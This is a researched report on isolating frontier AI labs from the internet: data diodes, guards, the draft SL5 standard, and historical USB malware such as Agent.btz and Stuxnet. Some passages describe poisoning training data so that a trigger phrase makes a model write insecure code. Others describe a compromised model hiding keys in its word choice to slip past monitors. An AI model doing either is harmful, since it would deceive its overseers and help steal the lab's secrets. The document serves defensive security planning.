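Once an attacker is inside an isolated network, perhaps through an infected drive or as an employee, old flaws work as well as they would anywhere else. CISA's strictest deadline allows three days to fix a flaw that attackers already use and that gives total control, even on a machine that outsiders can't reach. Flaws like the 21 in the Windows test are particularly useful to an insider who has an ordinary account and wants an administrator's powers.

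Slow patching weakens an air gap mainly against the less capable attackers it ought to stop easily. A leading state with its own stock of undisclosed flaws gains only a little from a network's old software, while weaker attackers gain more. An employee with a grudge and no special skill could not have written a kernel exploit in 2020, but might now get one for a few thousand dollars by using a capable enough model.

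It probably makes sense for an isolated lab to keep a fast route for the few urgent fixes and bring in the rest in batches. When CISA analysed one large agency, only 1 percent of the flaws had to be fixed within three days, and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. The lab could also rely less on patching by adding defences that work even when a batch is late. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out whole classes of memory error, and adding hardware protections that make other classes hard to exploit.

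### What AI researchers would lose

AI development depends on the internet more than most classified work does. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues want security standards for AI data centres to be "productivity-optimised". *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes how much such centres bring in from outside.

Public code is the easiest of these to replace. Researchers build models with free software libraries such as PyTorch and DeepSpeed, which rely on many others. A lab can keep a copy of the public libraries inside the isolated network and update it with each batch. Researchers would wait days or weeks for a new library, and the copied libraries would have the patch lag described above.

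How often a lab needs fresh data depends on the work. A lab can bring in a large body of text once and train on it for months. Guo and Tomlinson also describe training on data that arrives continuously, and models that fetch current documents before they answer. Neither works normally behind an air gap. Agents that learn to use websites would need copies or simulations of the sites.

Extra computing capacity is even harder to get. An ordinary company that runs short of chips can rent more from a cloud provider, but an air-gapped lab can use only the chips on its own network. It may not even be able to combine the chips at its own sites. The draft SL5 standard's *Security Architecture* places each weight enclave, the separately isolated part of the network that holds the weights, in a single building and requires any transfer out of it above a set limit to travel on encrypted disks. Chips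 that train one model together exchange results constantly, so this rule might make training across several sites impossible. The draft mentions one speculative workaround, in which the sites train separately and swap results by disk once a day.

A frontier lab can run its own model inside the isolated network, so it would lose only its competitors' coding agents, the AI programs that write and test software. A company without a strong model of its own would have to fall back on one with openly available weights. Both would lose more by isolating as outside tools improve.

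Staff who work from home or from other countries would have to move, travel or change jobs. Outside collaborators would too, unless the lab can give them useful work on an ordinary network. No one has published a measurement of how much all this would slow a frontier lab.

A lab could partly predict how much isolation would slow its work before it builds anything. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to heads of security, suggests recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and then finding an offline substitute for each. Wikipedia is easy to replace because anyone can download it. Isolation would cause the biggest slowdowns in work that relies on sites for which nobody can find a substitute.

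## How do data cross the boundary on purpose?

Software updates and training data have to get into an isolated network, and its results are of little use until some of them get out. Owners therefore set up official crossings. The four common kinds, from strictest to most permissive, are drives that staff carry by hand, one-way hardware links called data diodes, one-way links with software that inspects the data, and two-way systems called guards. The term "cross-domain solution" usually means one of the last two, though *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022) also uses it for diodes and hand-carried drives.

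Strictly speaking, a network with a diode or a guard is no longer air-gapped, because it has a permanent link to the outside. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) warns that a permanent link without strong controls is likely to undermine the benefits of isolation.

### Drives and scanning stations

A hand-carried drive connects two networks only briefly, but malicious software can cross with the files while the drive is plugged in. A later section describes cases where this happened.

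The usual precaution is a scanning station, a separate computer on which staff check each drive and its files before the drive goes inside. According to the UK company Logiq, a small isolated site may need little more than a scanning station and strict rules for drives. Staff also get any required approval and log the transfer for later audit. New Zealand's security manual also limits who may supply data to classified systems. GCSB's *Data Import and Export* requires trusted sources to be on a short list that the accrediting authority has approved.

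A scan can still miss new malware. A drive can also carry data both ways, so the one that brings in an update can take secrets out unless it stays inside afterwards. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) calls USB transfers cumbersome and insecure and describes diodes as the better option. The US Defense Department seems to agree, since its briefing *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024) lists fewer infections and leaks from drives among the reasons to install a cross-domain solution. Carrying drives by hand is the strictest method only in that the connection is brief.

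### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has a transmitter and a receiver at each end. A data diode has only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so light cannot travel back. A firewall also restricts traffic, but it does so in software, so an attacker who takes it over can rewrite its rules, whereas no software can reverse a diode. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* reports that the inventor of an early version considered it completely one-way unless the photodetector itself started emitting light.

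The hardware can be cheap. Story and den Besten built a diode from about $70 of parts: two converters that turn network signals into light, and a fibre splitter between them. The sending converter transmits only when it detects incoming light, so the splitter returns some of the converter's own light to it. Tape covers the unused transmitter on the receiving side. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, and most of the difference probably pays for software, testing, certification and support.

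The software is the harder part. Most file transfers and web connections use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver acknowledges what arrives and the sender resends anything that is lost. No acknowledgement can come back across a diode, so a TCP connection cannot open.

Commercial products solve this with a proxy, or intermediary computer, on each side of the diode, as Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* explains. The source computer sends data to the first proxy over a normal two-way connection. That proxy sends the data through the diode in a one-way format, and the second proxy opens a new, ordinary connection to the destination.

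The receiver still can't ask for a lost piece again, so the sender adds redundant data that the receiver can use to work out what is missing. To protect the numbers 5 and 9, for example, the sender could also send their sum, 14. If the 9 gets lost, the receiver subtracts 5 from 14 to recover it. Real error-correcting codes apply the same idea to large blocks of data and can replace many missing pieces at once.

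In Story and den Besten's Linux tests, about 99.99 percent of the missing packets (the small units in which networks send data) had crossed the fibre and reached the receiving computer, but its program read them too slowly and the memory set aside for them overflowed. Losses came in clusters, so a spare copy sent right after the original might be lost too. Story and den Besten wrote a program that sends data in groups of 100 packets and then repeats each group. It completed 10,000 one-gigabit transfers without a failure, averaging 2.35 seconds each, or about 425 megabits per second. A free program called lidi, which uses error-correcting codes, reached about 620 megabits per second, but it was fully reliable only after they raised the repair data from the default 2 percent to 50 percent.

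Ten thousand gigabits is only 1.25 terabytes, so these tests do not rule out occasional failures in a much larger transfer. The receiver can detect a failure by comparing checksums, short codes computed from the data, but someone then has to tell the sender by another route. Story and den Besten note that commercial vendors publish no reliability data.

Some products are faster than the home-made diode. *SINA OneWay H*, a manufacturer's sheet in NATO's product catalogue, lists a speed of up to 1 gigabit per second for a diode approved for Secret networks. NCC Group's *Sophisticated protection against sophisticated attacks* (2023) lists versions of the Fox DataDiode that run at 1 and 10 gigabits per second. If an AI lab wanted to import 15 trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, it would have to move 60 terabytes. That would take 13 days with the home-made diode, between five and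 six days with a 1-gigabit product at full speed, and about 13 hours with a 10-gigabit product. A diode is therefore fast enough for text, though large video collections might need several in parallel.

Slow patching on isolated networks is also less of a problem for diodes than for firewalls because, according to *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), diodes seldom need patches. The proxies on either side of a diode are ordinary computers, however, and do need them.

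### Which way the diode points

What a diode protects depends on its direction:

| Direction | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inwards | Secrets leaving through the link | Malicious files entering | A classified network that collects public data |
| Outwards | Attacks entering through the link | Secrets leaving | A power plant that sends readings to its head office |

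Two formal security models describe these guarantees. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, if no information can leave a system, its secrets are safe even when an attacker controls the machines inside. Under the Biba model, less trusted systems cannot corrupt a system that receives nothing from them. Both guarantees assume data have no other route across the boundary, such as an employee carrying a drive.

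Many organisations need traffic in both directions, and a common design uses two diodes, one each way. This gives up both guarantees, because an attacker can send malware in through one diode and have it send secrets out through the other. Each direction still has its own path, so the owner can apply different checks to each, and security then depends mainly on those checks.

### What a guard checks

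A guard is a cross-domain solution that blocks all data by default and passes only data that meet a written policy. Adam contrasts this with a firewall, which restricts connections that are normally open. A one-way link with content filtering applies similar checks to data moving in a single direction.

The main risk from incoming files is malware. One defence is to convert each file into another format that keeps the information but discards the original structure. For example, turning a spreadsheet into a plain table removes any small programs hidden in it. According to New Zealand's manual, conversion can destroy most malicious active content. If users need the original format, the guard can take the file apart, remove whatever does not match the format's specification, and build a clean copy. It should do the same for files nested inside other files. It then checks the result against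 a strict description of the expected content.

A complex format is hard to describe completely because the values in a file depend on one another. For example, an image's stated width has to agree with the amount of data that follows. Bratus's *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, guidance from the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends generating the checking program automatically from a formal model of the format, since programmers who write the checks by hand may miss some of these relationships.

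The main concern with outgoing data is that secrets will leak. Military messages in a fixed format have a field for their classification, which the guard compares with the level of the destination network. Free text is harder to check, because a filter can search for forbidden words, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that this alone won't stop a deliberate thief. Many systems therefore require a person to approve each release. The reviewer needs to know the subject, and without technical help will often miss hidden content, especially when documents are long or numerous.

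There are practically unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data. According to the Australian guidance, a system that handles complex files can reduce how much data these hidden channels can carry but is unlikely to eliminate them.

Staff who only need to look something up may not have to transfer a file. An access solution lets them control a computer on the less secure network from their own desk. It sends out their keystrokes and mouse movements and brings back a picture of the screen. According to Adam, this is the most widely deployed type of cross-domain solution. A researcher in an isolated lab could use one to read the web without leaving the room. However, someone may type a secret into the wrong window, and malware may break through the software that keeps the two networks apart.

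### How the United States approves them

US approval of cross-domain solutions goes through the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, part of the National Security Agency. The office has operated since 2017 and writes the security requirements for these systems, called "Raise the Bar". Green Hills Software dates their first publication to 2018, and the office updates them every year. They apply to every cross-domain solution that the government operates, and to those developed for sale to foreign militaries through its official programme.

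A system must be on the office's list of approved products before it can connect to most of the Defense Department's classified networks. To be listed, it must pass tests in a certified laboratory, which took months for X-ARBITOR, a transfer system from the Air Force research laboratory AFRL. Testers then examine the system again where it will operate, and its accreditation must be renewed every year. Adam advises agencies to buy or modify an existing product if they can, because developing a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

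Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* predicted that the stricter requirements would raise costs, affect performance and lead some suppliers to leave the market. Owl sells these systems, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the prediction is plausible. According to the Australian guidance, running costs are also likely to be well above those of other systems of similar size, partly because the work needs cleared specialists.

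A private AI lab with no government network would not need this approval. It might still want to follow the requirements, but the office distributes them through Intelink, a restricted government service. The lab could perhaps buy a commercial product from the approved list, but it would struggle to judge its own design by the same standard.

British guidance is easier to obtain. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is meant for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from a breach, which describes a frontier lab fairly well. According to Digital Watch's summary, *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, designers should build a sequence of functions that gradually increases confidence in the data as they cross. The guidance rejects the idea that a single box between two networks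 can eliminate the risk.

### Training data coming in

An inward-facing diode suits an AI lab that trains models on public data, because nobody can steal the weights through it. But training data can do harm even when the files contain no malware. An attacker might publish web pages that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Format conversion does not stop this attack, because it is designed to preserve a file's content, including the harmful text.

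The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues treats such material as a form of malicious code. Automated detectors must first examine all outside data in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. The rule covers text, images, audio, video and code. Data that pass may enter, and the rest go into quarantine for human review. The draft prohibits external network connections, but it is unclear whether that includes diodes. If it does, staff would have to carry the data in from the staging area on drives.

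Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliable detection of adversarial content is an unsolved research problem and that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries." Human review does not solve this problem, because the detailed rules have reviewers look at data that the detectors flagged or could not process. A person may therefore never see poisoned data that the detectors miss.

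Even the flagged data could be too much to read. If detectors flagged one token in 10,000 of the 15 trillion in the earlier example, reviewers would have to read 1.5 billion tokens, or roughly 1.1 billion words. At 250 words a minute, this would take one person 75,000 hours, or more than 37 years of full-time work. The draft allows a lab to review only a sample.

It also calls for the lab to record which version of a detector screened which data, so that staff can rescan old data when detectors improve. Rescanning is useful before training. If a scan finds poisoned data after training, deleting the file does not remove what the model learned from it, and the lab may have to retrain.

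Code needs its own procedure for crossing the boundary. The lab must test and sign all code before it runs inside a weight enclave, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively. They can try out new code in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network.

### Model outputs going out

A model's answers are harder to label than military messages. A single answer may be harmless, but a competitor could use millions of them to train a model that imitates the original. The draft standard therefore lists outputs as well as weights among the assets to protect. A guard that checks each answer separately would miss this risk, so it would also have to count how many answers each recipient gets.

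The draft suggests processing outputs inside the weight enclave and releasing only what people need. The lab could remove the model's written reasoning, combine results into summaries, or release only a plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out. The draft's main reason is to save outgoing capacity, which it also proposes capping in hardware (a later section covers such limits). Shorter outputs also leave less room for hidden data.

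A compromised model could hide data in its choice of words, and neither a word filter nor a human reader would be likely to notice. At one hidden bit per token, a 6-terabyte set of weights would need 48 trillion tokens of output, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit into 256 tokens, a paragraph or two. The draft calls for keys to be stored in dedicated hardware that the host computer cannot read, which should make them harder for a compromised machine to obtain.

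## How has malware crossed air gaps on removable media?

Attackers have exploited hand-carried drives more than any other authorized way to move data across an air gap. In 2008 a fairly crude worm reached the US military's Secret and Top Secret networks on USB sticks, and the clean-up took almost 14 months. Stuxnet, a far more elaborate worm, probably destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Spies have used the same route against embassies and government offices in search of documents, which are tiny compared with the weights of a frontier model.

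### The usual chain

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the publicly known malware of this kind and found that most of it works in roughly the same way:

1. The attacker infects an internet-connected computer used by someone who also carries drives to the isolated network. Emails with malicious attachments or links are a common method.
2. The malware waits until someone plugs in a USB drive, then copies itself onto it.
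3. Someone takes the drive inside and plugs it into an isolated machine, where the malware runs.
4. The malware collects files and hides copies on the drive.
5. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware there sends the files to the attacker. It may also load new commands onto the drive for the next trip.

The hardest step is usually getting the malware to run on the isolated machine. Some malware exploits a flaw in Windows and runs as soon as the drive is plugged in. Some relies on tricking a user into opening it, for example by disguising a program as a folder or document. In other cases an accomplice runs it deliberately. An accomplice can also prepare the drive and bring it back out, so the attack doesn't need a connected computer.

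Even when everything works, the attacker's communication is slow and unreliable. If staff carry the drive across once a week, sending a command and getting the result takes at least a week, whereas an ordinary hacker would wait seconds. About half of the malware that ESET studied could not receive commands. It searched for file types that its makers had chosen in advance and could not change afterwards.

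### Agent.btz and the US military

Agent.btz was a variant of SillyFDC, a three-year-old worm that copied itself from drives to computers and back. The security company Symantec had rated SillyFDC a very low risk in 2007, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010). The fullest account of what followed is *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), which draws on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew of the operation.

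The worm had been circulating on the internet for months when it turned up on the military computers of a NATO government in June 2008. That October, analysts at the US National Security Agency noticed a program on SIPRNet, the Secret-level network, trying to contact an outside computer for instructions. The worm had also infected JWICS, which carries Top Secret intelligence.

Nobody has established how the malware got in. Officials told Nakashima that someone in Afghanistan, where most of the infections were, had probably used a drive in an internet café and then in a classified machine. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, quotes a popular version from Wikipedia in which the drive had been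 left in a car park. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified the first one.

It is also unclear who made the worm. US officials suspected Russian intelligence from early on, and Russia called the accusation groundless. Some former officials thought Russian criminals might have written it. Military personnel who worked on the clean-up were reluctant to blame a hostile government, and Shachtman wondered why a spy agency would launch such a weak attack. Lynn agreed with him that the worm was not the most capable threat but insisted that it was tied to a foreign intelligence service.

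Lynn called the infection a "digital beachhead" from which data could be sent to foreign servers. According to Nakashima's officials, no evidence emerged that the worm ever reached its controller or delivered any secrets. Shachtman notes that the classified networks had very thin connections to the internet, so the worm would have had trouble sending signals out. However, ESET counts Agent.btz among the malware that can also pass data across an air gap on USB drives, and many infected drives were in circulation. An officer who took part said it was unclear how much information the worm had collected and whether any of it got out.

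The military called the clean-up Operation Buckshot Yankee. The worm was sending requests for instructions, so the analysts first wrote a program that answered them with an order to shut down. They trucked a server to a nearby office of the agency that runs the military's long-distance networks and tested the program there the day after senior officials learned of the breach. The program worked, but staff still had to find each infected computer, take it offline, clean it and reformat its disk.

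The cleanup was difficult partly because the military did not know what computers it had. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, said he asked how many were on the network and could not get an answer for over a month. The rate of new infections fell in early 2009, and the cleanup took nearly 14 months in all.

In November 2008 the Defense Department banned USB drives worldwide. This was the most controversial order of Operation Buckshot Yankee, because officers in the field used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. Shachtman dates the end of the ban to February 2010, but Nakashima, writing almost two years later, described it as only partially lifted, after other security measures were introduced. The department therefore seems to have replaced a general ban with limited permission. The operation also sped up the introduction of a system for detecting threats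 on individual computers and helped make the case for US Cyber Command, the military organisation responsible for cyber operations.

The case is good evidence that a large isolated network with loose rules about removable drives will pick up ordinary malware, much as an office network does, but it is much weaker evidence that such malware can steal data from it.

### Seventeen frameworks in fifteen years

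The ESET study covers 17 "frameworks", meaning sets of malicious programs that work together. Each framework had to include a hidden offline way of communicating between an isolated system and the attacker, even if it could only send data out. ESET drew on publications by more than ten organisations and did some analysis of its own.

All 17 malware frameworks in ESET's study used USB drives to cross the gap, and all were written for Windows. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature, which starts a program when someone connects a drive. Microsoft had fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files in the decade before the study, but offline machines that missed any of those fixes remained vulnerable. ESET found no confirmed case of malware crossing an air gap by sound or radio, methods covered in the next section.

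SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* lists who was thought to be behind each one:

| Attribution | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| DarkHotel | Retro, Ramsay |
| Sednit | USBStealer |
| Tropic Trooper | USBFerry |
| Equation Group | Fanny |
| Goblin Panda | USBCulprit |
| Mustang Panda | PlugX |
| Uncertain or disputed | Flame, miniFlame, Gauss, Agent.btz, ProjectSauron, Stuxnet, USBThief |
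| Known only from the Vault 7 leak | Brutal Kangaroo, Emotional Simian, EZCheese |

The names in the first six rows are researchers' labels for hacking groups. Researchers commonly link Sednit to Russian military intelligence and the Equation Group to the US National Security Agency. Vault 7 was a leak of CIA documents, and ESET had no samples of the three tools described in it.

ESET concluded that every framework was designed for some form of espionage. That conclusion follows partly from its definition, which excluded malware that only destroyed things and sent nothing back. Stuxnet met the definition because it also collected information about engineering projects on the machines it infected. ESET's finding about USB drives is more informative, since the definition would have allowed any other hidden channel.

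The count of seventeen frameworks is almost certainly too low. Security companies find much malware through reports that their products send back automatically, and isolated machines send none. USBStealer existed by 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014, and several other frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them. Most seemed to become inactive soon after they were exposed. Their operators may have abandoned them, or they may have kept working on isolated machines whose antivirus software was too old to recognise them.

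None of the malware on the list targets Linux, which AI companies' training clusters mostly run, so none of it would work there as written. That is only mildly reassuring, because these tools were built for government office computers, and a group that could write them could presumably write a Linux version if the target were worth it.

The study also leaves some individual cases partly unexplained. Schneier writes in *Ramsay Malware* that Ramsay collected Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder and could spread by attaching itself to programs on removable drives. ESET had not found how Ramsay's operators got the files off the isolated machines.

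### GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper

GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats, has built two toolsets that could reach isolated machines. ESET found the first at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, in August 2019. Malware on a connected computer first had to spread to an isolated one by USB drive. The drive brought back a description of the isolated machine, which the attackers used to choose further programs. The drive then carried those programs in, and could bring out documents on a later trip. To steal documents this way, the attackers needed USB drives to cross the gap at least four times.

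ESET did not find the component that first infected the drives or the one that must have copied files from the isolated computers, so it inferred how both worked from the tools it did find and from another GoldenJackal worm. It also could not tell how the group first got into the embassy's connected computer.

GoldenJackal used the second toolset against a national government organisation in an EU country from May 2022 to March 2024. The group divided the work among many small programs. Some collected files from USB drives, some passed them between computers on the local network, and some sent them out through Google Drive or Outlook email accounts. ESET noted that it was unusual for one group to build two such toolsets in five years. ESET could not link the group to a particular country, though one term in the code weakly suggests Russian-speaking developers.

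A more recent campaign, Ruby Jumper, comes from APT37, a group backed by North Korea. Researchers at the security company Zscaler found it in December 2025 (Park, 2026, *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*). When the victim opens a malicious shortcut, it installs the malware and displays a decoy document, an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. One component replaces files on USB drives with shortcuts of the same name, so opening one on another computer infects that computer too. Another carries commands into the air-gapped network and stolen data out. Other tools in the campaign can record keystrokes, sound and video.

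Park attributes the Ruby Jumper campaign to APT37 with high confidence, but describes what the tools can do without naming any isolated network that they breached. A file the malware needs to infect new machines was empty when first installed, so the operators would have had to fill it later. The campaign is therefore evidence that North Korean hackers have prepared to attack isolated networks, but it does not yet show that they have breached one.

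These newer tools use the same basic method as those from 15 years earlier, so it apparently still works often enough to be worth the effort.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was built to break machinery at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it. It became public in 2010, after at least one version had been in use for years.

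That early version was apparently active by late 2007. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the malware secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one part of the plant. That part held about 2,952 centrifuges, so the attack could have affected nearly a thousand. The Institute suggests this might have damaged many of them without making the operators suspicious.

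Later versions, from 2009 onwards, instead changed the speed of the centrifuges by attacking the frequency converters, which control how fast the motors turn. In both versions the worm concealed its activity. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) explains that it rewrote the programs on the plant's industrial controllers and hid the changes from the operators. eWeek's *Symantec: Stuxnet Targeted 5 Organizations in Iran* reported that a second sabotage routine in the later code was disabled.

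#### The way in

Engineers program such controllers with Siemens's Step 7 software and carry the project files from one computer to another. The early version spread by infecting those files on removable drives and local disks, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*. Later versions also exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files that let the worm run from a drive without anyone opening a file. Once the worm was inside a network, infected computers could pass newer versions of it to each other.

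Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, which let researchers reconstruct its path. Symantec traced 12,000 infections in its samples to five organisations in Iran, which the attackers had targeted in three waves between June 2009 and May 2010, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Stuxnet software worm hit 5 industrial facilities in Iran*. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* attributes all of the more than 100,000 infections known by September 2010 to the same five organisations, though Symantec could trace only those in its samples.

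The five organisations all worked in industrial processing, Liam O Murchu of Symantec told reporters. According to the Iran Times, Natanz probably had no internet access, so the attackers likely targeted companies that might have dealings with it and waited for someone to carry the worm in. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from it* (2014) explains that, according to the worm's own records, every infection began outside the plant. Early reports had assumed instead that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz and then spread around the world.

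*How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports a more direct route, in which an Iranian engineer recruited by the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either installed the worm himself from a USB drive or infected a plant engineer's system.

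In January 2024 Modderkolk published a different account in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. It named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked for a transport company in Dubai and had married an Iranian. One source said the worm was on a water pump he installed at Natanz. SecurityWeek quoted Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, as objecting that a water pump cannot carry a copy of it. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time of the attack, would not confirm the story because the details were still classified. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident about two weeks after the attack.

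Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, points out that the 2019 article does not mention Van Sabben and describes an Iranian agent instead. There may have been two agents, or one account may be wrong. The use of an agent is easier to reconcile with the contractor route. Symantec's traces begin in June 2009, so they leave open the possibility that a person planted the 2007 version. The attackers may have had an agent at first and needed the contractors later.

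The 2024 article also reported that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion, a figure its source attributed to Hayden. Cluley and two well-known malware researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubt this figure. If it were right, Stuxnet would have cost at least as much as the largest operation in RAND's top class of attacker. In the Netherlands, the argument has been mostly political. *De Volkskrant* reported that the AIVD had not informed the Dutch government. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes the debate that followed over how much the services themselves had known.

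#### The damage

The best evidence of damage comes from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors counted the centrifuges. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed by November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them, or 11 to 12 percent. In *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant?*, the Institute for Science and International Security considers Stuxnet a plausible cause because the frequencies in its code fit the type of centrifuge used there. Iran's president acknowledged that a software attack had affected centrifuges, but Iran did not say that Stuxnet had attacked the plant.

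Some estimates are higher, such as the figure of around 2,000 that Bob gives in *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*. Centrifuges of this type also broke often in normal use, so it is hard to know how many of the losses the worm caused.

Stuxnet set back Iran's nuclear programme less than its fame suggests. A later report by the Institute, quoted in the Iran Times, found that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Losing centrifuges may still have hurt, because the Institute thought that Iran might have the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000. Iran had about 9,000 in place and had broken perhaps 1,000 in routine operation, which left enough materials for another 2,000 to 5,000. Replacing 1,000 lost to Stuxnet would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve.

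#### Why it needed no way out

Stuxnet could carry out its sabotage without contacting anyone because its makers had built in a description of the target, including the number of frequency converters and how many motors each should control. The worm did nothing harmful on computers that did not match this description. Later versions could also contact a server if they reached a connected machine.

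The attackers needed information from inside before they started. Zetter and Modderkolk report that the Iranian agent supplied data for the worm's development, so in that account a person had already taken the data out. Afterwards, the inspectors' counts would have given the attackers a rough idea of the results. Anyone trying to sabotage a training run in an isolated AI lab would similarly have to learn a good deal about the lab's systems first, and a current or former employee would be an obvious source.

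### How much a drive can carry

Documents are much smaller than model weights. One of GoldenJackal's later tools ignored most files larger than 20 megabytes, and a 6-terabyte set of weights is 300,000 times that size. Drives are large enough to hold the weights, but a drive's owner would notice if malware left no room for other files.

Suppose that malware can hide 10 gigabytes on a drive without anyone noticing, while an accomplice can fill a whole 2-terabyte drive. The number of outward trips is then:

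| What leaves | Size | Trips with malware hiding 10 GB | Trips with a full 2 TB drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as stored | 6 TB | 600 | 3 |
| Weights compressed sixteenfold | 375 GB | 38 | 1 |
| Code and research notes (assumed size) | 1 GB | 1 | 1 |

At one trip per working day, 600 trips would take well over two years. The sixteenfold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved would cut this to less than eight weeks. But the malware would have to compress the weights inside the isolated network, on powerful enough computers, and track which pieces had already left.

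The malware would also have to reach the weights. A researcher's desktop computer would not normally hold them, and the servers that do need not have usable USB ports. Known USB malware is therefore a bigger threat to a lab's code, passwords and research notes than to its weights. GoldenJackal's tool did not apply its size limit to files whose names suggested passwords or keys.

Staff at a lab that followed the draft SL5 standard, however, would routinely carry encrypted disks large enough to hold a whole model. They would have to make sure that those disks were never plugged into an internet-connected computer. A later section covers the separate problem of an accomplice with a drive that large.

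### Where each chain could have been broken

Most of these attacks depended on something that a fairly simple measure would have prevented. ESET (2021) recommends keeping email off the connected computers or isolating it from them, disabling USB ports, cleaning drives before they go inside, stopping programs from running directly from a drive, and checking isolated machines regularly. Matched to the cases above, the most useful measures look like this:

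| Case | Before the drive goes in | When the malware tries to run | Once it is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.btz | Scan the drive for known malware | Turn off autorun | Watch for unexpected outgoing signals |
| GoldenJackal, 2019 | Use drives that have never been in an ordinary office computer | Block programs on removable drives | Never let a drive back out |
| Ruby Jumper | Isolate email and downloads on connected computers | Block programs on removable drives | Never let a drive back out |
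| Stuxnet | Refuse contractors' drives and rebuild project files | Little would have helped | Measure centrifuge speeds independently |

Agent.btz was the easiest to stop. It was a variant of a three-year-old worm, and a security company had analysed it four months before the NSA found it on SIPRNet. An up-to-date scanning station might well have caught it, and turning off autorun would have kept it from starting by itself. The analysts caught it at the last step, when it tried to communicate outside the network, but by then it had spread across several countries.

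GoldenJackal's first toolset and Ruby Jumper both relied on a person opening what looked like a folder or file but was really a program or a shortcut to one. If the isolated computer had blocked programs on removable drives from running, the attack should have ended there. Even if the malware had run, a rule that drives brought in must never leave would have kept the embassy's attackers from getting any information out of the infected machine.

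Stuxnet was harder to stop because it used flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about, so neither prompt patching nor a scanner was likely to work. Engineers also had a legitimate reason to bring in the project files that it infected. Once inside, the worm falsified what operators saw on their monitoring system. Their best chance was probably a separate sensor that measured the motors' speed and had no connection to the controllers, which would have shown that something was wrong.

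Removing every USB port would have blocked the drives in all four cases, but updates and data still have to get in. The US military's experience suggests that people resent a ban if they have no good alternative, and some will look for ways around it. One alternative is an inward-facing data diode, which lets nothing back out. That would have been enough against GoldenJackal, provided staff did not also carry drives. Stuxnet could still have passed through the diode in an infected project file, unless a filter rebuilt the file on the way.

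## Can data leak out as radio waves, sound, light or power use?

A lab that blocks its USB ports and admits data only through a diode still runs equipment that gives off radio waves, sound, light and heat, and draws varying amounts of power. An eavesdropper can sometimes read secrets from what a machine emits in normal use, without touching it. Spies have done this since at least the First World War. Malware already inside a computer can also make it emit signals on purpose, which creates a covert channel. This has worked in many laboratory tests, but nobody has confirmed it in a real attack. Both methods are much better suited to stealing keys and passwords than model weights.

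### What eavesdroppers have recovered

In the First World War, field telephones often used the ground as their return wire. Enemy troops pushed metal rods into the earth, connected them to amplifiers and listened in, as Kuhn recounts in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*.

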